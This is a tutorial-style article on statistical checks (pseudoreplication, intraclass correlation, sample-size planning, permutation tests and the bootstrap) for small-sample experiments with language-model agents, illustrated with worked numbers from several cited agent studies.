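# Bootstrap, leave-one-out and round-subset checks in small-sample experiments with AI agents

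## Runs, rounds and what counts as one observation

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a description of a situation, chooses an action or writes a message, reads what happened next, and chooses again. Researchers who use these agents as experimental subjects run one agent or a group through the same task several times in each of two or more versions of an experiment, then compare the average outcomes. Each repetition takes computing time, so there are usually few of them, and a difference between averages of five or eight repetitions can easily arise by chance.

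Researchers commonly address that worry with three checks. In the bootstrap, they redraw the observed repetitions at random, thousands of times, and see how much the difference varies. In a leave-one-out check, they delete each repetition in turn and recompute the difference. In a round-subset check, they keep every repetition but recompute the result on only some of the steps inside it. All three checks depend on what the researchers count as one observation, and a wrong choice invalidates the results.

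In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had agents play a security dilemma, a game in which each agent does best by attacking while the other holds back, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack. The game ends as soon as any agent attacks, or after ten periods without an attack. A **condition** is one version of the experiment. In the baseline condition the agents cannot communicate, and in another they can post public messages. A **run** is one complete, fresh execution of the experiment under one condition, here a single game. Papers also call this an iteration, repetition, replicate or seed. A **round** is one step of interaction inside a run, here a period. The **effect** is the difference in the average outcome between two conditions. Chupilkin ran 20 games per condition with each of four models. An attack ended 65% of the 80 baseline games and 42.5% of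 the 80 games with messages, so the effect of communication was −22.5 percentage points.

The **unit of analysis** is what a researcher counts as one independent observation. Chupilkin counts games. In the baseline, 52 of 80 games (65%) ended in an attack, nearly always in the first period, and the other 28 ran through all ten periods. Counting periods instead would give about 333 observations, 16% of which contain an attack. The agents' behavior is the same in both calculations, but counting periods gives a peaceful game about ten times the weight of a violent one.

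### Why two runs of the same prompt differ

Agents carry nothing over from one run to the next, and every run of a condition begins with the same prompts. The runs still come out differently, mostly because of sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. In the repeated-prompt tests of *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), almost every repeat at temperature 0.7 gave a new answer.

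Outputs vary even at temperature zero. At that setting, the same tests on two older models found distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces much of this variation to the way servers handle requests. Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. A server typically processes each prompt in a batch with other users' prompts, and the batch size can change the order of addition. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks.

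A difference of one token can spread through the rest of a run, because the model generates each new token from the text so far. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 attempts by programming agents at a benchmark of 500 software tasks, with ten identical runs of each setup. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different solution strategies. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not help. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), clinical agents also placed different medical orders in repeated runs on the same case, and the median divergence came at the first step in three of the study's four arms.

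When a run has several agents, chance variation can also spread from one agent to the others. A remark that one agent happens to make enters the text the others read, and it is part of every agent's history from then on.

### Eight copies of one model discuss a budget

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) studied whether copies of one model stay interchangeable after they have talked to each other. Each run has eight agents, all copies of Qwen3-122B-FP8 with the same standing instructions and settings. In the main scenario, Greenfield, the agents sit on a committee that divides $10 million among education, healthcare, green spaces, infrastructure and economic development. Four agents receive a private brief with education-oriented data, and the other four receive one about wellbeing, green space and mental health.

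In the interaction condition the agents then talk in pairs for 30 rounds, only ever with members of their own group of four, and carry memories from round to round. In the no-interaction condition they get the same briefs and do not talk. Before and after, every agent fills in the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5, which yields scores on five traits and has nothing to do with budgets. The outcome is how far the answers drift:

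drift of one agent = sum over the five traits of |score after − score before|

This number can lie anywhere from 0 to 20. Zheng and colleagues average it over the eight agents of a run, so that each run contributes one number. For Greenfield those numbers are:

| Condition | Mean drift in each run, from lowest to highest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction (8 runs) | 1.3750, 1.5000, 1.5625, 1.6250, 1.6250, 1.8125, 1.8750, 2.0625 | 1.680 |
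| No interaction (5 runs) | 0.3750, 0.6250, 0.6250, 1.0000, 1.1875 | 0.7625 |

The effect is the difference between the two averages, +0.917, or about 0.18 rating points per trait. That is modest on a five-point scale, but the two sets of runs do not overlap, since the lowest run with interaction (1.3750) is above the highest run without it (1.1875). A second scenario, Riverton, in which a firm's committee splits a budget for adopting AI, gave +0.912. The size of the effect varied widely on other models.

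Agents that never spoke to anyone also drifted, by 0.76 on average. This drift is sampling noise in the measurement, because the agents answered the questionnaire at temperature 0.7. When Zheng and colleagues gave the saved agents the questionnaire again at temperature zero, those that had not talked gave the same answers before and after, and the contrast between the conditions rose to +1.227.

In five extra control runs, the agents produced a matching number of messages and memories privately, with no partner. Their drift averaged 1.450, so three quarters of the +0.917 also appears when an agent writes alone for 30 rounds. The remaining 0.230 could well be chance (p = 0.14, the probability of a difference at least that large if the condition made no difference). The +0.917 is best read as the effect of the whole interaction treatment, including the long history that conversation produces,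 and not as the effect of having a partner.

### Why agents and rounds do not add to the count

The Greenfield comparison involves 13 runs but 104 agents, 64 that talked and 40 that did not. Counting each agent as an observation would make the sample eight times larger without adding any runs. This would risk **pseudoreplication**, a term Hurlbert (1984) coined in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* for testing for a treatment effect when the treatment is not replicated or the replicates are not statistically independent.

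In his central example, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves in a lake decompose at different rates at depths of one metre and ten metres. She puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. The sixteen bags may show a statistically significant difference, but this establishes only that the two spots differ. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert makes a related point about fish physiology, where researchers often keep all the fish for one treatment in a single tank. A small chemical spill in that tank reaches every fish, and the result looks like an effect of the treatment. Similarly, an odd remark in the second round of a discussion can influence all eight agents, and the result can be mistaken for a treatment effect.

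The mistake is common among people who know statistics. Hurlbert found it in 48% of the ecological field experiments he reviewed that used significance tests. More than thirty years later, in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) examined 200 animal studies that treated parents and measured offspring. They found the mistake in 46% of the studies, and another 32% were reported too vaguely to judge.

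Lazic and colleagues also give three criteria for a genuine replicate. The experimenter must assign each unit to its condition independently of the others and apply the treatment to each unit separately, and the units must not influence one another. If a unit doesn't meet these criteria, they advise moving up one level. A single agent in the interaction condition meets none of them. The experimenter can't turn on discussion for one committee member and leave it off for the other seven, and the members' influence on one another is what the experiment studies. The run is one level up and meets all three criteria.

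Rounds of the same discussion are not independent observations, because each round builds on the earlier ones. Round 17, for example, starts from everything that happened in rounds 1 to 16. Measuring an outcome in all 30 rounds describes the discussion more fully, but the sample size is still one discussion. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of taking two blood samples from one rat, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. There are then twice as many samples as rats, but the sample size is still the number of rats. Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, lists "temporal" pseudoreplication, which is treating successive measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units, among the most common errors in his field.

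The choice between agents and runs matters more when there are few runs. It changes little for the main Greenfield effect, where a test on agents gives a p-value below 10⁻⁷ and a test on runs gives 0.0008. Zheng and colleagues also ran a smaller check with part of the agents' memory system switched off, comparing three runs with three. There, a test on agents, with 24 on each side, gives p = 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, while a test on runs gives p = 0.10. Both tests use the same data and the same estimated effect (+1.71), but only the test on runs reflects how many times the experiment was carried out.

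Even separate runs can fail to count as separate observations if nothing in the setup lets their results differ. Zheng and colleagues asked agents to divide the budget at temperature zero. In a condition with neither briefs nor discussion, all three runs returned identical answers, so they count as one observation.

### Measuring the dependence

The **intraclass correlation**, or ICC, measures how alike the members of a group are. It is the correlation between the scores of two members of the same group, here two agents from the same run. It is also the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between runs. An ICC of 0 means that knowing one agent's drift doesn't help in guessing that of another agent in the same run, and an ICC of 1 means that all eight agents in a run have the same score.

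The ICC determines how many independent observations a set of agents is worth. Suppose each run has m agents, each score has variance σ², and any two scores from one run have correlation ICC. The sum of the m scores then has variance

m σ² + m(m − 1) × ICC × σ²

and dividing by m² gives the variance of the run's mean:

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

Unrelated agents would give σ²/m. The bracket is therefore the factor by which dependence inflates the variance, and statisticians call it the **design effect**. Dividing the number of agents by it gives the effective number. The multiplier m − 1 means that a weak correlation does real damage in large groups: with 30 rounds per run in place of eight agents, an ICC of only 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.9. (For rounds the formula is only a rough guide, because neighbouring rounds usually resemble each other more than distant ones do.)

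Zheng and colleagues estimated the correlation in each scenario and condition. They set negative estimates to zero before computing the design effect, so that a group's effective sample size could not exceed its number of agents.

| Scenario and condition | ICC | Design effect | Agents | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfield, interaction | −0.079 | 1.000 | 64 | 64.0 |
| Greenfield, no interaction | 0.129 | 1.905 | 40 | 21.0 |
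| Riverton, interaction | 0.034 | 1.240 | 64 | 51.6 |
| Riverton, no interaction | 0.043 | 1.300 | 40 | 30.8 |

The design effect is largest for Greenfield without interaction. With eight agents per run, it is 1 + 7 × 0.129, or about 1.9, so the 40 agents provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. Treating all 40 as independent would make the sample seem nearly twice as large as it effectively is.

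The highest correlation is among agents that never talked, and the only negative one is among agents that did, which is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that talking makes agents dependent. A negative ICC means that the run means are closer together than they would be if the agents were unrelated. The means of the eight interacting runs in Greenfield have a standard deviation of about 0.22, compared with about 0.35 expected if agents with the same individual spread were grouped at random.

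Chance alone could explain the whole pattern. If the true correlation were zero, an estimate from five runs of eight agents would have a standard error of roughly 0.09, and one from eight runs roughly 0.07. All four estimates are within one and a half standard errors of zero. A handful of runs is too few to estimate the correlation precisely, so the 0.129 does not establish dependence, and the −0.079 does not justify counting 64 agents as 64 observations.

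Biologists disagree somewhat over how much weight an estimate of this kind deserves. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, a reply to Lazic and colleagues, treats the absence of correlation between measurements as the central issue. On that view, a researcher who could show that the correlation is zero might fairly count each agent as one observation. Nobody can show this with so few runs, so the case for counting each run as one observation must also rest on the design. The experimenter assigns discussion to a whole group at once, and its members then shape each other's histories.

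The correlation between agents in a group also depends on what one measures. The Greenfield discussions gave a negative ICC for drift, but between round 5 and round 30 agents came to word their beliefs more like the other members of their own group.

### One simulation per condition

When an experiment has only one run per condition, the run cannot serve as the unit of a statistical test. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents replay a large human experiment on cooperation. In one condition, 625 agents sit on a grid and repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with their four neighbours, and in another the neighbours change every round. For most tests the researchers could run only one simulation per condition, so they computed their intervals by resampling the agents within that simulation.

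One outcome was persistence, the share of rounds in which an agent repeats its previous choice. It was 0.579 on the fixed grid (95% interval 0.573 to 0.586) and 0.610 with changing neighbours (0.604 to 0.615). The intervals are narrow and don't overlap, but it would be hasty to conclude from this that changing the neighbours makes agents more persistent.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues correctly describe their intervals as "capturing uncertainty due to agent heterogeneity". Each interval shows how much the average would move with a different set of agents drawn from the same finished simulation. It doesn't show how much the average would differ in a second simulation, and adding agents would narrow the interval without changing that. Comparing the two values of persistence therefore means comparing two individual simulations. The interval is doubtful even as a measure of uncertainty due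 to agents, because redrawing agents one at a time treats neighbours as independent, although they reacted to each other throughout the simulation.

A single simulation of this kind may still be a good guide, because much of the individual luck should average out across 625 agents with only local contact. The researchers also ran 20 simulations on each of the two fixed networks, and the curves relating an agent's cooperation to its neighbours' were much the same every time. These repeats are evidence that one run is representative, at least for those curves.

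### Three questions about one effect

The right unit depends on the claim. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) collected many answers to each prompt from a model and counted each prompt, rather than each answer, as one unit, because answers to the same prompt are correlated. A run is the right unit for the claim that discussion makes these eight copies drift under these instructions. A claim about language models in general would need a larger unit.

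It helps, then, to separate three questions that one could ask about the +0.917:

- Would the effect recur in new runs of the same setup, with the same model and prompts and fresh randomness?
- Does it hang on one unusual run, or on some of the rounds?
- Does it hold for other models, and for prompts outside this **prompt family**, meaning the set of prompts in an experiment that share one template, wording and format?

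## How many runs each condition needs

The Greenfield effect of +0.917 comes from eight runs with interaction and five without. Whether 13 runs are enough depends on how much runs of the same condition differ, how small an effect the researchers want to detect, and how often they will accept a wrong answer.

A significance test can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant difference when the condition has no effect. The usual 5% threshold for p-values limits false positives to one in twenty experiments where the condition has no effect. A miss is a real effect that fails to reach significance. **Power** is the probability of detecting a real effect of a stated size. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, which means missing a real effect of that size one time in five.

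### The sample-size formula

Let SD be the standard deviation between runs of the same condition, gap the true difference between the two conditions, and n the number of runs in each. The average of n runs has variance SD²/n, so the difference between two such averages has standard error

SD × √(2/n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true gap. For 80% of them to pass 1.96, the gap itself must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, at 2.80. Setting gap = 2.80 × SD × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

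n = 15.7 × SD² / gap² ≈ 16 × SD² / gap²

runs in each condition. A gap as large as the SD needs 16 runs per condition, and a gap half that size needs 64. Planning for 90% power raises the 16 to 21. If the two conditions have different spreads, 8 × (SD₁² + SD₂²) takes the place of 16 × SD².

The formula treats the SD as known, so it slightly underestimates the number of units needed when samples are small. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) gives the number needed for a before-and-after design, both with a known SD and with one estimated from the data. Estimating the SD raises the requirement by about two units, from 12 to 14 for a large gain and from 124 to 126 for a small one.

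### One programming task, 52 runs per pairing

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured the spread between runs unusually closely. A coding agent edits a working program to improve its predictions of whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The program trains a model, which the researchers score on a million flights that no agent has seen. They use the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The unedited program scores 0.7148.

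The main experiment combined three agents (the software around the model) with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times, using the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. Among runs that kept to the task's data rules, the pairing averages lie between 0.7361 and 0.7456, a range of 0.0095. The typical SD within a pairing is 0.0107, so runs of the same pairing vary more than the pairings differ from each other. Scoring noise explains almost none of this variation, as its standard error is about 0.0005.

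The researchers then worked out what a smaller study would have found. They compared the average of every possible set of three runs from one pairing with the average of every possible set of three from another pairing on the same model. The weaker pairing came out ahead in 28 to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pairings, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

In the researchers' further 156 runs on the model GLM-5.3, the widest gap between two agents was 0.0067. For that gap and an SD of 0.0104, the sample-size formula gives 16 × 0.0104² / 0.0067², so a reliable comparison would take about 39 runs of each agent.

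| Comparison | Gap | SD | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the six pairings | 0.0095 | 0.0107 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 0.0104 | 21 |
| Two agents on GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 0.0104 | 39 |
| Two agents on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.0053 | 0.0107 | 66 |
| Two agents on GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 0.0104 | 113 |

These counts are probably too low for a new study. The agent rows use the widest gap on each model, chosen after seeing the results, and the widest of several noisy gaps tends to overstate the true gap. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka advise basing the sample size of a planned comparison on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

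Single runs can be unreliable even when the average difference is well established. With about 150 runs of each model, the larger model's average gain of 0.0091 is 7.1 standard errors from zero. But if each model were run only once, the smaller one would still do better 28% of the time.

When the goal is to get a good program, a few runs can work well. Keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the median score by 0.0081 over a single attempt, almost as much as switching to the larger model did.

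Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs programming agents need on their 500-task benchmark, where a run is one complete pass through the tasks. The median SD between runs was 1.5 percentage points. At that SD, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36, or 18,000 task attempts. The number of runs needed to detect a 1-point improvement ranged from 8 for the least variable setup to 51 for the most variable.

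Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recount a similar debate about random seeds among reinforcement learning researchers. Henderson and colleagues argued in 2018 that variation between runs made reported improvements hard to interpret. By 2021, Agarwal and colleagues were recommending interval estimates because comparisons based on a few runs had proved unreliable.

### Why the number differs so much between experiments

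The formula depends only on the ratio of SD to gap, which can vary greatly even within one experiment. In *The Energy Society* by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), five agents spend energy on every token they generate, earn it by answering questions, and shut down when they run out. The researchers told the agents to maximize either their own energy or the group's, and ran each version with five seeds.

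The group objective kept each of the two larger models active for 5.2 more of the 30 rounds on average. For one model, the average rose from 5.2 rounds (SD 1.6) to 10.4 (SD 1.7), and the formula gives only about two runs per condition. For the other, it rose from 14.0 (SD 9.5) to 19.2 (SD 2.6), and the formula gives 29. Five seeds were therefore enough for the first model but far too few for the second, despite the equal effects. Hansen and colleagues warn that their five seeds give little statistical power.

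The ratio depends partly on how much averaging happens inside a run, on the model and on the difficulty of the task. A run of 500 tasks averages out much of the luck on individual tasks, which a run on a single task can't do. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had models make 64 attempts at each question on GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. On its hardest questions, differences between attempts at the same question made up about 70% of the variation in GPT-4o's results and 37% in GPT-5's.

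The number of runs needed can change with the choice of outcome, even when the runs are the same. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rescored their finished programs on flights from the following year. The larger model's advantage shrank from 0.0091 to 0.0027, and the spread between runs shrank proportionally less, so the number of runs needed to detect the advantage rose from 21 to 82.

Yes-or-no outcomes need many observations, because each one carries little information. If an outcome occurs with probability p, its SD is √(p(1 − p)). In Chupilkin's security dilemma, messages lowered the share of games ending in attack from 65% to 42.5%. For a difference of that size, the sample-size formula gives about 75 games per condition. The 80 games pooled over four models are barely enough, and the 20 games on any one model are too few. Rare outcomes need even more observations. A study needs about 4,000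 independent replies from each model to tell a misbehavior rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

Large effects, by contrast, can need very few runs. Every rule-abiding run in the flight-delay experiment beat the unedited program, and the average improvement was 2.7 times the SD. In Greenfield, the SD between runs is 0.22 with interaction and 0.33 without, so the effect of 0.917 is more than three times the typical SD, and the formula gives fewer than two runs per condition.

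All of this assumes a decent estimate of the SD, which a small pilot study doesn't provide. With five runs and roughly normal results, the true SD could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The required number of runs depends on the square of the SD, so it could be anywhere from a third of the calculated number to eight times it. With 30 runs, the range for the SD narrows to between 0.8 and 1.3 times the estimate. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures the instability of model reasoning, uses 30 runs per configuration.

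### The same seeds, played twice

In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had four agents each manage one company in a supply chain of supplier, factory, distributor and retailer. The outcome is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. In one condition, a fire stops the supplier's production for three of the twelve periods. Amar ran each condition with three seeds, which fixed the customers' demand but not the models' sampling.

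Amar then played the games again with the same seeds, prompts and settings. With GPT-6 Luna, the factory's ratio after the fire on seed 2 was 6.9 in the first round and 113.4 in the second. The fire's apparent effect on the factory's average ratio also changed. In the first round, the average was almost the same with the fire (59.5) as without it (63.6). In the second, it was about six times higher with the fire (99.4) than without it (17.1).

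Failed calls to the model, as well as chance, contributed to this reversal. Some calls failed in the first-round games without a fire, and the software recorded each failure as an order of zero, which inflates the ratio. The games with a fire had no failed calls in either round, so it is fairer to compare both sets with the second-round baseline, which had only one failed call. The factory's ratio is then higher with a fire in both rounds, at 3.5 and 5.8 times the baseline. The distributor's ratio still changes direction, falling from 16.6 without a fire to 10.2 with one in the first round, but rising to 38.5 in the second.

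Supply chains are prone to this because each company's orders are the next company's demand, so a small difference in an early decision grows as it passes along. Three games per condition were too few to measure the effect of the fire on this model, but they were enough to show a much larger difference between the models and a scripted policy that only passes on the orders it receives. In both rounds, both models that Amar reran produced higher ratios than that policy at every company.

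### The exact permutation test

The formula helps to plan an experiment. Once the runs are finished, an **exact permutation test** can give a p-value without assuming that the results follow a normal distribution. It compares the observed effect with the effects under every possible reassignment of runs to conditions. Zheng and colleagues used it for their main comparisons, and for Greenfield it works as follows:

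1. Compute the observed effect, 1.680 − 0.7625 = +0.917.
2. Put the 13 run means together and ignore which condition each came from. If interaction made no difference, any eight of them could equally well have been the interaction runs.
3. List every way of choosing eight runs out of 13. There are 1,287.
4. For each choice, compute the average of the eight minus the average of the other five.
5. Count the choices whose difference is at least as far from zero as +0.917, including the actual one, and divide by 1,287.

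Every interaction run is higher than every run without interaction, so the actual assignment gives the largest possible difference, +0.917. Swapping the two runs nearest the boundary (1.1875 and 1.3750) gives the next largest, +0.856. Labeling the five highest runs "no interaction" gives the largest difference in the opposite direction, −0.769. Of the 1287 possible assignments, only the actual one gives a difference of at least 0.917 in either direction, so p = 1/1287, or about 0.0008.

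The test requires the labels to be interchangeable when there is no effect. Running all of one condition on Monday and all of the other on Tuesday may violate this requirement, because a provider may change its servers or its model overnight. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had to consider this possibility because they ran their two GLM models on consecutive days. A change at the provider is an unlikely explanation for their result, since their earlier runs of both models overlapped in time and showed a similar gain (+0.0075). Alternating the conditions from the start avoids the problem.

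The number of possible assignments also sets a lower limit on the p-value:

| Runs in the two conditions | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 2/252 = 0.0079 |
| 6 and 6 | 924 | 2/924 = 0.0022 |
| 8 and 5 | 1,287 | 1/1287 = 0.0008 |

With groups of equal size the numerator is 2, because swapping all the labels gives the same difference with the opposite sign. The lowest possible p-value for three runs against three is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so this test can never reach the 5% level with six runs split evenly, however large the effect. Zheng and colleagues got this minimum value when they switched off part of the agents' memory. Four runs against four can reach the 5% level, but only if the results from the two groups do not overlap, since the next possible p-value is 4/70, or 0.057.

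An experiment therefore needs enough runs to detect the effect and enough for the test to be able to reach the chosen significance level. For Greenfield, the formula's answer of fewer than two runs correctly reflects how large the effect is, but a permutation test with two runs per condition could not give a p-value below 0.33.

### Five seeds and fifteen comparisons

The lower limit matters more when a study makes many comparisons. Twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false positive on average if there are no effects. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons.

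*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulates a network of 80 agents whose willingness to cooperate follows fixed equations. A language model proposes messages to influence them. In the governed condition, rules filter the proposals and favor milder ones. In the unconstrained condition, the system picks whichever proposal is expected to produce the most cooperation. A third condition applies only the filter. The researchers ran each condition with five seeds and compared the conditions pairwise on five outcomes, for a total of 15 comparisons.

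On four of the outcomes, including the agents' autonomy and the fairness of their treatment, every governed run scored higher than every unconstrained run. The researchers' Mann–Whitney test, a permutation test on ranks, gave p = 0.0079, the lowest value possible with five runs per condition. Multiplied by 15, that becomes 0.12, which is not significant.

No result could have passed the correction, which requires an uncorrected p-value below 0.05/15, or 0.0033, because comparing five runs with five can't produce a p-value below 0.0079. A sixth run in each condition would have lowered that minimum to 0.0022. Naming one main comparison in advance would also have solved the problem, since that comparison would need no correction.

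The failure is weak evidence about the effects, which are very large. The difference in autonomy is 10.7 times the SD between seeds. De Curtò and de Zarzà reasonably put more weight on these effect sizes than on the corrected p-values, although five seeds give only a rough estimate of the SD, and so of any effect measured in SDs.

### Why small experiments exaggerate the effects they find

An experiment with low power will usually miss a real effect. When it reaches significance, it tends to overstate the effect, because only an unusually large observed difference can pass the threshold.

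Suppose the gap of 0.0053 between two coding agents, with an SD of 0.0107, is the true gap, and many teams each run the comparison. With five runs per agent, the standard error is 0.0068, so a team must observe a difference of at least 0.0133 for significance, which is two and a half times the true gap. Every team with a significant result will exaggerate the gap, even if its analysis is correct.

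| Runs per agent | Power | Smallest significant difference, as a multiple of the true gap | Average significant difference, as a multiple of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 48% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 66 | 81% | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The figures assume the SD is known and count significant differences in either direction. With five runs, about one in forty significant results puts the wrong agent ahead. With 66 runs, significant results exaggerate the difference between agents by about 10%.

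Researchers and journals make this worse by selecting striking results to follow up and publish. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one setup led another by 0.054 after a single run, and a large part of that lead came from one task. The difference later fell to 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. A team that planned its next experiment around the 0.054 would have chosen far too few runs, because overestimating a difference by some factor divides the planned number of runs by the square of that factor.

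### What a non-significant result leaves open

Small experiments also produce many non-significant results, which are easy to misread as evidence of no effect. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands language models recommend, calculates the power of a test comparing two sets of repeated answers. For a difference that is large by the usual conventions, the power is 0.15 to 0.19 with five answers per set and 0.43 to 0.63 with ten. So with five answers per set, a non-significant result is likely whether or not there is a large difference.

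In Greenfield, agents that talked drifted 0.230 more than agents that wrote alone (p = 0.14). Given the spread of those runs, detecting a true difference of that size would take about 19 runs per condition. The comparison had eight and five, so its power was only about one in three. Talking to a partner may well add drift beyond what writing alone produces, but there were too few runs to tell.

A non-significant p-value alone doesn't show how large the effect could still be. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the Greenfield comparison on other models, again with eight runs against five, both Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4.1-mini gave p = 0.11. For Llama-4-Scout, the estimated effect was +0.533 and the upper limit of the 95% interval was +0.99, so an effect as large as the original +0.917 is still possible. For GPT-4.1-mini, the estimate was +0.112 and the upper limit was +0.22, so an effect that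 large is very unlikely.

A researcher can use an equivalence test to show that a difference is small. The test starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, and a significant result is evidence against that assumption. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect the limits of their authorization, ran the whole benchmark five times on each of five models to find out how far a single run could be trusted. The mean distance between a run's pass rate and its model's five-run average was 3.0 percentage points. An equivalence test ruled out a mean of 3.5 points or more (p = 0.0003) but could not rule out a mean of 3 points or more.

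## Resampling the runs: the bootstrap

An exact permutation test gives a p-value but no range for the size of the effect. The **bootstrap**, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, provides such a range by repeatedly redrawing the observed units with replacement and recomputing the effect. The usual summary is the **percentile interval**, which runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recomputed effects. Researchers read it as a 95% confidence interval, but with five runs per condition its **coverage**, meaning how often intervals built this way contain the true value, is clearly below 95%.

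### One resample by hand

For the Greenfield comparison, the procedure is:

1. Draw eight runs at random from the eight interaction runs, putting each one back before the next draw. Some runs will come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw five runs in the same way from the five without interaction.
3. Subtract the average of the second draw from the average of the first.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, typically 10,000.
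5. Sort the differences and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

One pass through steps 1 and 2 might give:

| Condition | Runs drawn | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 1.3750, 1.5000, 1.5000, 1.5625, 1.6250, 1.6250, 1.8125, 2.0625 | 1.633 |
| No interaction | 0.3750, 0.6250, 1.0000, 1.1875, 1.1875 | 0.875 |

This draw includes the 1.5000 run twice and omits the 1.8750 run. Its difference is +0.758, below the observed +0.917. Zheng and colleagues made 50,000 such draws and obtained a percentile interval from +0.620 to +1.205.

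Ideally, the researchers would repeat the whole experiment thousands of times to see how much the effect varies. The bootstrap imitates this by using the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs the setup could produce. As Hesterberg (2014) points out in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, the redrawn differences center on the observed effect, not the true one. Resampling therefore indicates how much an estimate like +0.917 tends to vary, but it never improves the estimate itself.

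The bootstrap is popular partly because it works for almost any statistic. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had agents move files without touching locked ones, and compared the benefit of reasoning before each command with the benefit of keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt. No simple formula gives an upper limit on the ratio of the second benefit to the first, so they recomputed the ratio in every resample and took the 95th percentile. For one model, keeping earlier reasoning had at most 7.6% of the benefit of reasoning before each command.

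### Which unit to redraw

The bootstrap treats whatever it redraws as independent, so the researcher has to redraw whole runs, with all their agents and rounds. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play a game for ten rounds and measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Each pair had 18 chances to switch, which gives 344,898 chances across the study's 19,161 pairs. But without messages, 91.5% of the agents running on one model, Qwen, switched every time. For such an agent, the first switch predicts the other eight. Lorè and colleagues rightly redrew whole pairs, 100 per condition in each setting.

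Resampling units smaller than a run makes the interval too narrow by a factor of about the square root of the design effect. For the Greenfield agents that never talked, the estimated design effect is 1.9, so an interval from resampling agents would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.4.

Some researchers redraw at two levels, first runs and then agents within each chosen run. Run averages already differ partly because of chance differences between individual agents, so the second step counts that variation again. When the run is the unit and every run has the same number of agents, redrawing only runs is enough, and redrawing agents as well tends to give wider intervals.

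Zheng and colleagues also measured the effect of the private briefs on agents that never talk, comparing five runs with three. Redrawing runs gives an interval of −0.825 to −0.050. The older interval in their appendix, which they describe as two-level, is −0.75 to −0.11. A two-level interval should be wider, because redrawing agents within each run adds variation, but this one is narrower. Its width is about what one gets by redrawing the 64 agents individually, so the computation probably skipped the step of redrawing runs.

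Paired resampling applies when runs in the two conditions share a starting point. In the file experiment, episode 17 begins from the same arrangement of files in every condition. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore resampled episode numbers and kept the matching episodes together, so the effect of an easy or hard start cancels out of the difference. If the two outcomes in a pair have equal variance and correlation r, pairing multiplies the width of the interval by √(1 − r). At r = 0.5, the interval is 29% narrower with no extra runs.

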